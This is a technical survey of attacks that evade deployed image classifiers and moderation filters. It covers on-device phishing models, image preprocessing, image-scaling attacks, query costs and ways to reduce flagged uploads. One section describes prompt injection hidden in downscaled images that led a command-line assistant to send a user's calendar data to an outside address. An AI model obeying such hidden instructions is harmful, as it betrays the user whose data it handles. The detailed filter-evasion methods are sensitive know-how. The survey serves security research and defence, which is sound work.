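Chromium's source code provides for a phishing model that holds a set of target embeddings, each with its own threshold. A Chromium (2023) file pairs this model with a separate network that turns an image into an embedding. Chrome can presumably compare a page's embedding with those of the pages that phishers often imitate. This would let Google add a new target without retraining the network. But both parts run on the user's computer, so an attacker should be able to calculate how to move a page's embedding away from every target.

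In May 2025, Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, which also runs on the device. Certain warning signs trigger it, such as a page that tries to take control of the keyboard (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*). The model reads the page and extracts signals, such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends these to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which makes the final decision. This applies to users who have switched on Enhanced Protection. Google announced plans in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* to extend the check to fake virus warnings and fake giveaways.

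Google runs this model on the device mainly because the user's browser receives the page that the scammer intends the user to see, rather than for privacy or cost. Bawa and colleagues write that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to find it, and that some sites show crawlers a harmless version. They also say that Google is working to counter two potential exploits. One is prompt injection, in which text on the page gives the language model instructions. The other is "timing bypass", which presumably means showing the harmful content when the model isn't checking the page.

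None of these descriptions mentions the attack by Miao and colleagues or makes clear whether Chrome still uses the network with 19 scores in 2026. Miao and colleagues don't report any contact with Google. Pourmohamad and colleagues had earlier told the Chrome team, in February 2021, that its on-device detection was missing most phishing pages. The team agreed and said it was working on improvements.

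### Familiar models in Android apps

Phone apps face the same problem, and many of their models are also easy to recognise. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Android apps and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were identical copies from a Google software package. Of the remaining 85 models, 43 had a structure more than 80 per cent similar to that of a model in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 61 per cent, but 43 of 85 is 51 per cent.) About half of the 43 derived from MobileNet.

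Developers rarely have enough data to train an image classifier from scratch, so they take a public network, replace or add a few layers at the end, and train the result on their own pictures. An attacker who recognises the public network therefore has a close surrogate for the developer's model. Some model files had "mobilenet" in their names, so an attacker could guess the origin without opening the file.

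Huang and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know which public network an app's model came from. They took ten apps with models derived from MobileNet and collected ten pictures for each. Using 11 attack methods, they made adversarial examples on the matching public network and tried them on the app's own model. On average, 23 per cent succeeded. When they used a randomly chosen public network instead, 7 per cent succeeded, and no attempt worked on six of the ten apps.

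Success depended strongly on how much of the public network the developer had kept. The two most vulnerable models were more than 96 per cent identical to their public originals. Attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on one and 57 per cent on the other, which was meant to identify skin cancers. The rates for individual apps are rough because each was tested with only ten pictures. Across the 110 combinations of app and attack method, the matching surrogate did better than the random one in about two thirds, did worse in one combination, and tied in the rest, often because neither surrogate had any success.

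These figures understate what an attacker could do with an unprotected app, because the researchers had the app's model and could have rebuilt it, as Miao and colleagues did with Chrome's. The experiment is a better guide to models that an attacker can't read because the developer has encrypted them or kept them on a server. If the attacker can guess which public network the developer started from, keeping the final weights secret protects the model less than it seems to.

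### What protection costs

Developers can try to protect a model on someone else's device by encrypting it or by obfuscating the program's code, which makes the code hard to follow. Liang and colleagues concluded that closed or obfuscated code would make an attack require more effort but wouldn't prevent it, because the classifier has to run on a machine that the attacker controls and can observe. Encryption has the same weakness, because the program has to decrypt the model before using it. Even if the weights stayed secret, the attacker could still run the model as often as they liked and use the query attacks from earlier sections, with no fees and no risk of a blocked account.

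Encryption takes developers extra work and depends on software that supports it. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that only a few development frameworks supported encryption, and cited an earlier survey in which 47 of 120 popular apps with deep networks protected their models. They also recommended changing a public network's structure and weights as much as possible. That makes it a worse surrogate, but the developer loses some of the savings that led them to use a public network.

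A second check on a server keeps part of the system out of the attacker's reach. In a discussion on the Chromium developers' forum, *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, a reply on behalf of the team explains that the models on the device need little computation and are designed to miss as little as possible. They therefore raise many false alarms, which the server's classification keeps from becoming warnings. This protects honest websites well but does much less against an adversarial page, because a page that scores low on the device never triggers the second check.

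To catch such pages, the server would have to look at some pages that the browser considers harmless, which reduces the user's privacy. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Enhanced Protection did something similar by sending Google the address of any page that wasn't on a local list of popular safe sites. Google says in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* that this setting gives twice the protection of the standard one, but Google also learns much more about what these users visit. Reports triggered by suspicious pages can also reveal private information when the pages are in fact harmless.

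Frequent updates make an attacker's copy of the model outdated. Chrome downloads its phishing models separately from new browser versions, and Chromium's code lets Google delete a bad model from a browser through its model server. Google can therefore react quickly, but it would have to do so very often to stop this kind of attack. Pourmohamad and colleagues saw six versions of the older, text-based classifier between September 2019 and April 2023, or about one every eight or nine months, but Miao and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to modify a page. Old pages may also still fool a new model, since adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks.

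For each update, Google has to train the model, test it for false alarms, and send it to users. Sending 3.05 megabytes to the roughly three billion people who use Chrome would take about 9 petabytes of bandwidth. Bandwidth and the time limit on the user's device are both reasons to keep the model small. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome abandoned the classification if it couldn't extract a page's features within half a second, so a page that took longer escaped the classifier.

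The scam detection that Google added in 2025 avoids one weakness of the older design because a page's behaviour triggers the check, rather than a score computed from its appearance. Safe Browsing then combines the language model's output with other information about the site. Changing a few pixels affects neither step. To avoid the check, a scammer has to give up behaviour such as seizing the keyboard, which helps the scam work.

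## Image processing between the upload and the model

Most of the laboratory tests described so far gave the network exactly the numbers the attack had computed. On a real site, saving the picture as an image file and processing it on the server both alter the small changes an attack depends on. An attacker can look up how Chrome shrinks its screenshots, but how a server processes images is harder to find out.

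### Pixel values come in steps

In an ordinary 8-bit image file, the smallest change to a pixel value is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Laboratory attacks often work with finer differences. RayS, for example, measures the distance to the decision boundary with a default tolerance of 0.001, according to Debenedetti and colleagues.

Suppose the search changes every pixel value by 0.030, then by 0.031, 0.032 and 0.033. In units of 1/255, these are 7.65, 7.91, 8.16 and 8.42, so all four round to 8 when the attacker saves the pictures. In the laboratory, the search sends four different inputs, but a real attacker would upload the same file four times. Searching from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 takes about 1,000 queries but produces only 256 different files. Bisection wastes fewer queries. Eight narrow the range to a single pixel step, so the last two of its usual ten would repeat earlier files.

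Debenedetti and colleagues set the tolerance to 1/255 in their test on a commercial detector. This avoids the repeats but doesn't restore the lost precision. RayS can then detect a better direction only if it brings the boundary nearer by at least 1/255. Once the change is down to 8/255, that is an improvement of at least an eighth. The laboratory version can add up many smaller improvements that the real attack can't detect.

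Rounding also interferes with attacks that change each pixel by a different amount. It shifts each value by up to half a step, and across the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image these shifts typically add up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.44. HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 untargeted queries was 0.84, so rounding would move such an image about half as far as the attack did. The shifts are close to random, so they seldom undo the attack when an image is well past the decision boundary, but they obscure the tiny changes the attack uses to explore that boundary.

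### What the server throws away

Resizing usually discards more image data than any other processing step. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves one pixel for every 21. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each group and ignores the others. Basic bilinear scaling blends four neighbouring pixels and ignores the rest. Cropping a 256-pixel square to 224 pixels removes 23 per cent of the picture, all from the edges.

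JPEG compression keeps a picture's pixel dimensions but removes detail. It divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most heavily, because people hardly notice them. Faint speckle consists largely of fine patterns, so the rounding removes much of it.

These processing steps make label-only attacks waste queries. Two different uploads can become the same picture after processing, so the second answer adds no information. Even when the answers differ, most of the attacker's noise may not have contributed to the difference. With nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 pixels, 95 per cent of the values in each of HopSkipJump's noise images never reach the model, but they still enter the gradient estimate. The attacker is searching 21 times as many dimensions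 as the model uses, so for the same number of queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 4.6 times smaller.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how image processing affects attacks on a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier. The table shows the average Euclidean distance that untargeted HopSkipJump reached, first when the attacker ignored the processing and then when the attacker knew it. Smaller distances mean a stronger attack.

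| Processing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Shrink, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear scaling made the attack seven times weaker by this measure, but the average change per pixel grew by a factor of only about 1.5, so the change isn't seven times more visible. A 1,024-pixel picture has 21 times as many values, so the same average change per pixel produces a Euclidean distance 4.6 times as large. That accounts for the entire increase with nearest-neighbour scaling, from 3.6 to 16.5. In that case the picture would look about as noisy as before, with most of the noise in pixels that the server ignores.

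### Attacking with the processing in mind

If the attacker knows how the server shrinks pictures, they can do it themselves first. They reduce the original to 224 by 224 pixels and run the attack on the small version, which the server's resizing leaves unchanged. Afterwards they look for the full-size picture that is closest to the original and shrinks to exactly the result they found. Common scaling methods are linear, so a matrix M can describe them, and the solution is

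x* = x + M⁺(a − Mx).

Here x is the original, a is the small adversarial picture, and M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. Using M⁺ gives the smallest full-size change that has the desired effect. An uploader who is content with a small picture could skip this last step.

This shortcut doesn't work for rounding and JPEG compression, because the model receives only rounded pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues instead apply the processing to each noisy copy before sending it and estimate the gradient from the noise that remains. They then use a smooth approximation of the processing to calculate how to change the original picture.

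Both 4-bit rounding and JPEG made the informed attack stronger than it was with no processing. This is probably because a tiny increase can move a value just below a rounding threshold up a whole level, so the model receives a larger change than the one made to the upload. Compression also leaves the attacker fewer directions to search.

Knowing the processing steps helps an attacker less when a service combines several, as real services do. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three common combinations with QEBA, a targeted label-only attack. Knowing the combination reduced the distance by 20 to 46 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the only step was nearest-neighbour shrinking and 60 per cent when it was JPEG.

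An attacker can find out what processing a service uses by guessing and checking. They first find two pictures that differ by one brightness step in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change will give them the same label. The attacker then guesses a processing step and makes changes to both pictures that this step would erase completely. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and the labels can't change, but if it is wrong, at least one label will probably flip.

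The researchers tried this on image classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company whose site publishes the settings of most models, so they could check their findings. They sampled ten models for each experiment. Identifying which of several common resizing settings a model used took 49 queries on average, finding a crop took 52, and finding a JPEG quality took 70. When the model could use any size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632, with large differences between models. The attacker has to do this only once and can use the result for any number of pictures. But the method can identify only steps that the attacker thought to include, and it needs a label for every query.

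In these tests, knowing how the images were processed mattered more than choosing the best attack. With nearest-neighbour shrinking, the weakest informed attack reached a distance of 5.8, while the strongest uninformed attack reached 16.5. With QEBA, the distances stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, and the gap between the informed and uninformed attacks remained.

### Pictures compressed after the attack

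An attacker who prepares a picture on a surrogate model doesn't waste queries on the target's image processing, but the picture must still fool the target after that processing. Ordinary resizing and cropping seem to weaken the attack only slightly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that many earlier studies left out the target's own processing. In its test, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation bound of 8/255, restoring that processing raised the targets' average accuracy on the attack pictures only from 86.16 to 87.79 per cent.

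Compression damages some attacks far more than others. In June 2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?* compared four attacks that use confidence scores, including a new one called ECLIPSE. Each attack altered photographs of cats until a ResNet classifier labelled them "dog". The researchers compressed the altered images as JPEG files and counted an example as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its "dog" score. They also trained a detector to recognise each attack from fine and coarse patterns in the images, and asked 127 people to rate how altered they looked.

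| Attack | Survived JPEG | Detector's score (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

The two attacks that survived image processing most often make coarser changes. Square Attack alters whole patches, and ECLIPSE blurs its gradient estimate, which spreads each change over neighbouring pixels. Without the blur, ECLIPSE's survival rate fell to 0.67 per cent. Square Attack's pictures were the easiest to detect, both for software and for the people surveyed. Those people were probably mostly under 30, since the researchers recruited them through student mailing lists and social media.

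Compression lowered the scores of 89 per cent of ECLIPSE's pictures by less than 0.3. The paper's conclusion describes all of these as successes, but ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score exceeds 0.5, so a picture that loses nearly 0.3 may end up at only about 0.2. Stopping so early makes any attack fragile, and compression would probably defeat fewer pictures if the attacker continued until the score was much higher.

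*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, August 2026) reports a similar drop for models that locate elements on a screen, which assistants that operate websites use to decide where to click. It tests attacks on two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, with white-box access and a bound of 16/255. Both models write the position of a click as digits, so a wrong hundreds digit moves the click much further than a wrong final digit. The untargeted attack therefore weights each digit by its place value to calculate the expected position of the click, then uses the gradient to push that position away from the correct element. The targeted attack raises the probability of the digits for another element, also giving the leading digits more weight.

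The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on screenshots that the models had handled correctly before.

| Processing | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.07% | 72.93% | 44.86% | 62.67% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 19.61% | 16.83% | 4.55% | 3.75% |
| Slight blur | 20.92% | 13.09% | 3.12% | 2.25% |

Some of the remaining untargeted successes may not be due to the attack. JPEG compression alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.20 to 79.25 per cent, so at least 6 per cent of the tasks it had previously solved failed without any attack. Such failures count as successes for the untargeted attack.

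These attacks did not account for the processing. Ran and Zhao computed their changes for the unprocessed screenshot, and the 2025 study compressed its pictures only after the attack had finished. An attacker with white-box access could include compression or blur in the calculation, and one who queries a live service gets answers that already reflect its processing. The low survival rates therefore apply to attackers who ignore the processing, and the results of Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that accounting for it would make an attack considerably more successful.

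### When shrinking is the weakness

Shrinking can also do the attacker's work. In an image-scaling attack, a picture looks like one thing at full size and like something else once the server has reduced it. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a visible picture S and a small hidden picture T, find the change Δ that solves

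minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ τ at every pixel,

where τ is a small tolerance and S + Δ must stay within the valid range of pixel values. The attack works because many scaling methods ignore most of the picture, so the attacker needs to change only the pixels that count.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth that measured 3,744 by 6,660 pixels. Basic bilinear scaling to 299 by 299 pixels reads four pixels for each pixel of the smaller image, or 1.4 per cent of this photograph. Lohn copied the shark into those pixels, so the classifier received an image of a shark even though people saw a sloth in the original photograph.

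The classifier correctly labels the scaled picture it receives, so even a network that resisted every adversarial example would give the same answer. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, not anything about the network. To evade an upload filter, an attacker would make the forbidden picture the visible one and hide a harmless one in it, which the classifier would receive after scaling.

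The hidden picture has to match the model's input size, however. Lohn combined 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, hiding one picture of each pair in the other, for InceptionV3, which uses 299 by 299 pixels. InceptionV3 identified the hidden picture 86.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as it identified ordinary pictures. VGG16, which uses 224 by 224, essentially never did, but stray pixels from the hidden picture still reduced its accuracy on the visible one from 71.3 to 34.3 per cent. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer.

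The known remedy is anti-aliased scaling, which averages all the pixels in an area instead of sampling a few. In Lohn's test, each pixel of the small picture covered about 45 pixels of the large one. Changing four of these moves a plain average by about 9 per cent of the intended amount. To get the full effect, the attacker would have to change nearly the whole area, which would make the hidden picture visible at full size. With anti-aliasing on, InceptionV3 identified the hidden picture 0.3 per cent of the time and the visible one 82.1 per cent of the time.

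Anti-aliasing reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points, and Lohn warns that it can be far slower for large images. In 2020, the widely used libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV left it off by default. An operator that can't change its scaling can look for the attack instead, because the altered pixels form a regular grid. Quiring and colleagues detected 99 to 100 per cent of attacks that replaced the whole picture. Attackers who knew about the detector could hide the grid from methods that look for repeating patterns, but not from methods that compare neighbouring pixels.

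Anti-aliasing doesn't help when the mismatch has another cause. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used files that look different on high-dynamic-range screens to get explicit pictures past all six commercial moderation services they tested.

### Hidden instructions in AI products

Systems built around language models also often shrink images, and these models can read text in an image and act on it. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes hiding instructions that became readable only when the image was shrunk. The attack worked on several products, including Google's Gemini app and Google Assistant. In the most serious case, a command-line assistant that had permission to use connected services without asking sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. The user never saw the shrunken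 image.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. The firm considers it more important to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation protects against hidden instructions of every kind, including those that a better scaling method would not stop.

Feedback makes these attacks more effective. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted their images according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. They report a success rate of 84.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for images prepared without feedback.

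*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which uses an image generator to work large letter shapes into busy textures such as leaves or fabric. Shrinking the picture averages out the texture and leaves the letters. The method doesn't depend on skipped pixels, so anti-aliasing would probably not prevent it. The researchers counted a success when a commercial model reported the text in the reduced picture but not in the 512-pixel original. This happened in 58.75 per cent of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68 per cent at 128 pixels, 6.85 per cent at 224 and 5.60 per cent at 336, so the method is weak at the sizes that image classifiers commonly use. When the researchers placed the pictures in web pages, the assistants browsing those pages did what the attacker wanted in only about 4 per cent of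 cases.

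## Query budgets, fees and the cost of rejected uploads

An attacker who knows how a server processes images still has to send it enough of them for the attack to work. Some operators accept no inputs from outsiders, and others charge for each one. A site that moderates uploads may charge nothing but suspend an account after rejecting a few of its images. For most current attacks, suspension is a more serious obstacle than fees.

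### How many queries operators allow

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of the replies, 34.6 per cent met the conditions for a black-box evasion attack, but only 4.1 per cent met those for a white-box attack, which requires the model itself. Another 7.4 per cent of respondents let outsiders send inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on transferability.

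The researchers also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that published attacks need. They took the second number from an earlier overview of 22 papers on black-box evasion.

| Queries an outsider may send | Practitioners | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
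| Unlimited | 15.6% | 11 |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Eight of the 11 papers with a finite budget assumed 100 to 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5 per cent of practitioners set their limit in that range. Most practitioners allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

The mismatch matters less than it appears from the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or doesn't exist. Those rows add up to 24.1 per cent of practitioners for an attack that needs 1,000 queries and 28.9 per cent for one that needs 100, so a tenfold saving opens up few new targets. Getting far below 100 could add as many as another 15.5 per cent of practitioners, so attacks that need about 20 queries, such as DPAttack on commercial labellers, are a bigger advance than their query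 counts alone would suggest.

Surrogates also reduce the need for queries, and many companies make them easier to find by building on third-party models. In the survey, 48.1 per cent of respondents said they fine-tuned such models, and 24.3 per cent said they used none. The tests on Android apps showed that knowing the matching public network helps an attacker. But attackers can't download every third-party model, so the share of companies exposed in this way is probably smaller than 48.1 per cent.

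The survey is a weak guide to upload filters. Its respondents worked in fields as different as healthcare, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, and only about half had models in production. More than half reported inputs with at most 1,000 values, whereas even a small photograph has 150,000. Of the respondents' companies, 77 per cent had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The stated margin of error of about 6 percentage points assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited through social media, their own contacts and online communities.

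The answers also depend on what respondents knew and how they understood the questions. Nearly half said that outsiders couldn't query their model, yet only 36.5 per cent put the number of permitted queries at zero. Some may have counted queries from employees or clients. Grosse and colleagues point out that people can report only the access they know about, so real exposure may be greater. Respondents who answered "unlimited" may only have meant that nobody had set a limit, and the operator might still react to 50,000 versions of one picture. The researchers dropped a planned question about whether companies hide confidence scores because test respondents found it too specific.

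The survey found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the number of queries they allowed. The researchers suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. A company that sells image labelling has to accept queries from strangers, even if it knows a lot about attacks.

### What the queries cost in fees

Companies that sell image analysis usually charge by the picture. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues cited Clarifai's detector for sexual content, which cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after 2,500 free queries. At that rate, and without the free queries, their median attack on one picture would have cost about $28 if the attacker could see all the scores, $119 with only the top score and $6,480 with only labels.

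Recent prices are similar. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists moderation and labelling at $1.00 per 1,000 images, falling to $0.80 after the first million in a month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists either service at $1.50, and Hive's *Pricing* lists image moderation at $3.00. Clarifai has charged $1.20 for a ready-made image classifier, half its 2018 price for the detector. The table applies these prices to the 2018 attacks, again without free allowances.

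| Service | Price per 1,000 | All scores (11,550 queries) | Top score (49,624) | Labels only (2.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai in 2018 | $2.40 | $28 | $119 | $6,480 |
| Clarifai, more recently | $1.20 | $14 | $60 | $3,240 |
| AWS | $1.00 | $12 | $50 | $2,360 |
| Google Cloud | $1.50 | $17 | $74 | $4,050 |
| Hive | $3.00 | $35 | $149 | $8,100 |

Smaller companies charge similar amounts. Sightengine's *Simple, transparent pricing* lists plans starting at $29 a month for 10,000 operations, plus $0.002 for each additional operation. At those prices, the median top-score attack would cost about $108.

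Better attacks have reduced the cost of querying far more than lower prices have. RayS needed 225 queries for its result on a commercial detector of sexual content, which would cost between 23 and 68 cents at current prices. DPAttack's 20 queries on a commercial labeller would cost at most 6 cents. Free allowances may cover these costs. Microsoft's content safety service includes 5,000 free images a month, enough for 22 attacks of 225 queries. New AWS customers receive up to $200 in credits, which would pay for 200,000 queries.

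Some services limit the number of requests as well as charging for them. One Clarifai plan allows 100,000 requests a month, so the 2018 label-only attack would take 27 months on a single account. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but free-tier accounts are limited to 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day. Under those limits, the median full-score attack of 2018 would take just over two days, while a modern one with a few hundred queries could finish within two minutes.

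Fees and quotas of this size would still hinder an attacker who wanted to alter thousands of pictures, but not an attacker who cared about a single picture. They apply only to people who query the commercial service directly. Someone who uploads to a photo site pays no fee but risks losing the account.

### The price of a refusal

Most research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for a filter, because uploading a harmless picture is ordinary behaviour, while uploading a forbidden one can lead to a warning or a ban. They therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

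cost = Q × c + F × p.

An attacker makes Q queries in total, and the filter flags F of them as forbidden. Each query has a base cost c, which includes bandwidth, fees and the delays that a site imposes on very active users, and each flagged query adds a penalty p. Since p differs from site to site and outsiders can only estimate it, the researchers recommend that papers report both Q and F.

By this measure, the standard label-only attacks look much worse. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, when the goal was a small Euclidean distance, 51 to 54 per cent of the queries from OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. For RayS it was 74 per cent, or 244 of 328 queries, and for Boundary Attack it was 84 per cent.

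An attacker learns most from a query whose answer they can't predict. If acceptance and refusal are equally likely, the answer provides one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. This is why bisection tests the midpoint of the remaining range. HopSkipJump sends noisy copies of a picture that lies on the decision boundary, so about half fall on each side. An efficient attack therefore produces about one refusal for every acceptance.

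RayS and Boundary Attack get more refusals because they keep proposing pictures closer to the forbidden original, and most of these fail. When RayS finds a better direction, the new boundary is probably only slightly nearer than the old one, so most of the midpoints it then tests lie on the forbidden side.

Attacks that use scores usually have an even larger share of their queries refused. They start with the forbidden picture and lower its score until the filter accepts it, so every query before the last tends to be refused. Square Attack's average of 74 queries would mean about 73 refusals. The partial-information attack should have a smaller share refused because it starts from an allowed picture, but it needs thousands of queries.

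### Finding the boundary with fewer refusals

Debenedetti and colleagues reduce the number of refusals with a method taken from the classic puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Bisection is the quickest method when there are plenty of eggs, but someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks.

For an upload filter, the floors are the steps between an allowed picture and the forbidden original, and a refusal is a broken egg. Suppose there are 1,000 steps. Bisection finds the boundary in about 10 queries, of which the filter refuses about 5. A one-way scan starts at the allowed picture and moves towards the forbidden one until the first refusal. It takes up to 1,000 queries but only one refusal. The two methods cost the same when

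1,000c + p = 10c + 5p,

or p = 247.5c. In the worst case, then, the scan pays only if a refusal costs about 250 times as much as an ordinary query. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere along the line, the scan takes about 500 queries on average, and the break-even point falls to about 120.

A person with two eggs can do much better than either method. They drop the first egg every 32 floors until it breaks, then return to the last safe floor and go up one floor at a time with the second. This takes at most about 63 drops. The table gives the cost of each method, counting an ordinary query as 1.

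| Method | Queries | Refusals | Cost if p = 10 | Cost if p = 100 | Cost if p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 5 | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two-stage scan | 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 2,063 |
| One-way scan | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The two-stage scan is the cheapest of the three when the penalty for a refusal is between about 18 and 940 times the base cost. The one-way scan is therefore worth using only above that range, although it starts to beat bisection at a much lower penalty.

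Rounding to 8 bits makes most attacks harder, but it reduces the number of queries a scan needs. For an attack like RayS, a one-way scan then needs at most 255 queries, while bisection needs 8, with about 4 refusals. The break-even penalty between the two methods falls from about 250 to about 80.

### What the scans save in practice

Scanning can replace only an attack's searches along a line, not its one-query tests of new directions, so how much an attack gains depends on the share of its queries that go to these searches. That share is 64 per cent for RayS but only 7 per cent for HopSkipJump.

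RayS can also end a search early. Once it has an allowed picture at least 10 per cent closer to the original than the previous best, it can accept that picture and try another direction, often without any refusals. With one-way scans and early stopping, the attack on ResNet-50 needed 103 refusals instead of 244 to bring the median change down to 8/255, but the total number of queries rose from 328 to about 390. With two-stage scans and early stopping, the results imply about 138 refusals and 215 queries in total, both fewer than in the original attack.

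The one-way version also worked on two tasks more like real moderation, using a classifier that separated dogs from everything else and a public classifier of sexual content. Across these two tasks and the original ImageNet task, the attack needed 103 to 181 refusals to reach the same median change.

HopSkipJump is much harder to adapt. The researchers replaced its one-query tests with OPT's distance measurements, which give more information about each direction and, with a one-way scan, trigger only one refusal each. This reduced refusals from 953 to about 610 but raised accepted queries from about 800 to 1.1 million, which is more than 3,000 additional uploads for each refusal avoided.

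Debenedetti and colleagues adapted earlier proofs to show that OPT's gradient estimates, combined with scans, need fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's by a factor of d², where d is the number of pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that factor is more than 20 billion. In their experiment, however, OPT with scans needed 686 flagged queries and ordinary Sign-OPT needed 1,528. The proofs compare bounds on how the methods behave as problems grow, so they give little indication of the saving on an actual image.

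The most realistic test was against the commercial detector of sexual content. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which is visible, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The version with scans needed 311 queries to reach the same median, and 79 were flagged. It avoided 93 refusals but used 86 more queries, which is worthwhile even if the penalty for a refusal is no higher than the cost of an ordinary upload. Because 32/255 is a median, half of the pictures still needed larger changes at that point.

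### Choosing the next query by its price

The stealthy attacks give almost no weight to the number of accepted queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object in *Rewriting the Budget* that a million accepted uploads are a burden in practice. X, formerly Twitter, lets an account publish 2,400 posts a day. At that rate, the 1.1 million accepted queries of the stealthy HopSkipJump would occupy one account for well over a year, or about 470 accounts for one day. If X suspended each account after ten violations, the 610 refused queries would use up only 61 accounts. An attacker who had to finish within a day would therefore need more accounts for the accepted uploads than for the refused ones.

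Their framework works for any ratio r between the cost of a refused query and that of an accepted one. The search divides the remaining range in the proportion 1 to r. With r = 9 and 1,000 steps, the first query lies 100 steps from the allowed picture. If the filter refuses it, which happens about one time in ten, the range narrows to those 100 steps. Otherwise the search continues in the remaining 900 steps, with the next query 90 steps further on. When r is 1, the search is ordinary bisection, and as r grows it turns into the one-way scan. With r = 1,000, the researchers found that bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

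Attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate the gradient by adding noise to a picture exactly on the boundary. A modified version first moves the picture a little way into the allowed region, so the filter accepts most of the noisy copies. Each refusal is then more informative than an acceptance, so the estimate gives it more weight. If the filter accepts 90 per cent of the copies, each refusal counts nine times as much as an acceptance. The method sets how far to move the picture by balancing the number of refusals against the accuracy of the estimate, assuming that the boundary is nearly straight close to the picture.

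Salmani and colleagues added these changes to four existing attacks and tested them on ImageNet networks. When a refusal counted 100 times as much as an acceptance against a total budget of 150,000, HopSkipJump reached a median Euclidean distance of 4.66 without the changes and 2.16 with both. When a refusal counted only twice as much and the budget was 10,000, the distances were nearly the same, at 2.24 and 2.13. Their methods also did better than the stealthy HopSkipJump when only refusals counted.

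In the detailed results, the reported improvement of up to 40 per cent refers to the reduction in the size of the change to the picture at the same total cost, using the new gradient estimate alone. It doesn't mean that the attack costs 40 per cent less for the same picture.

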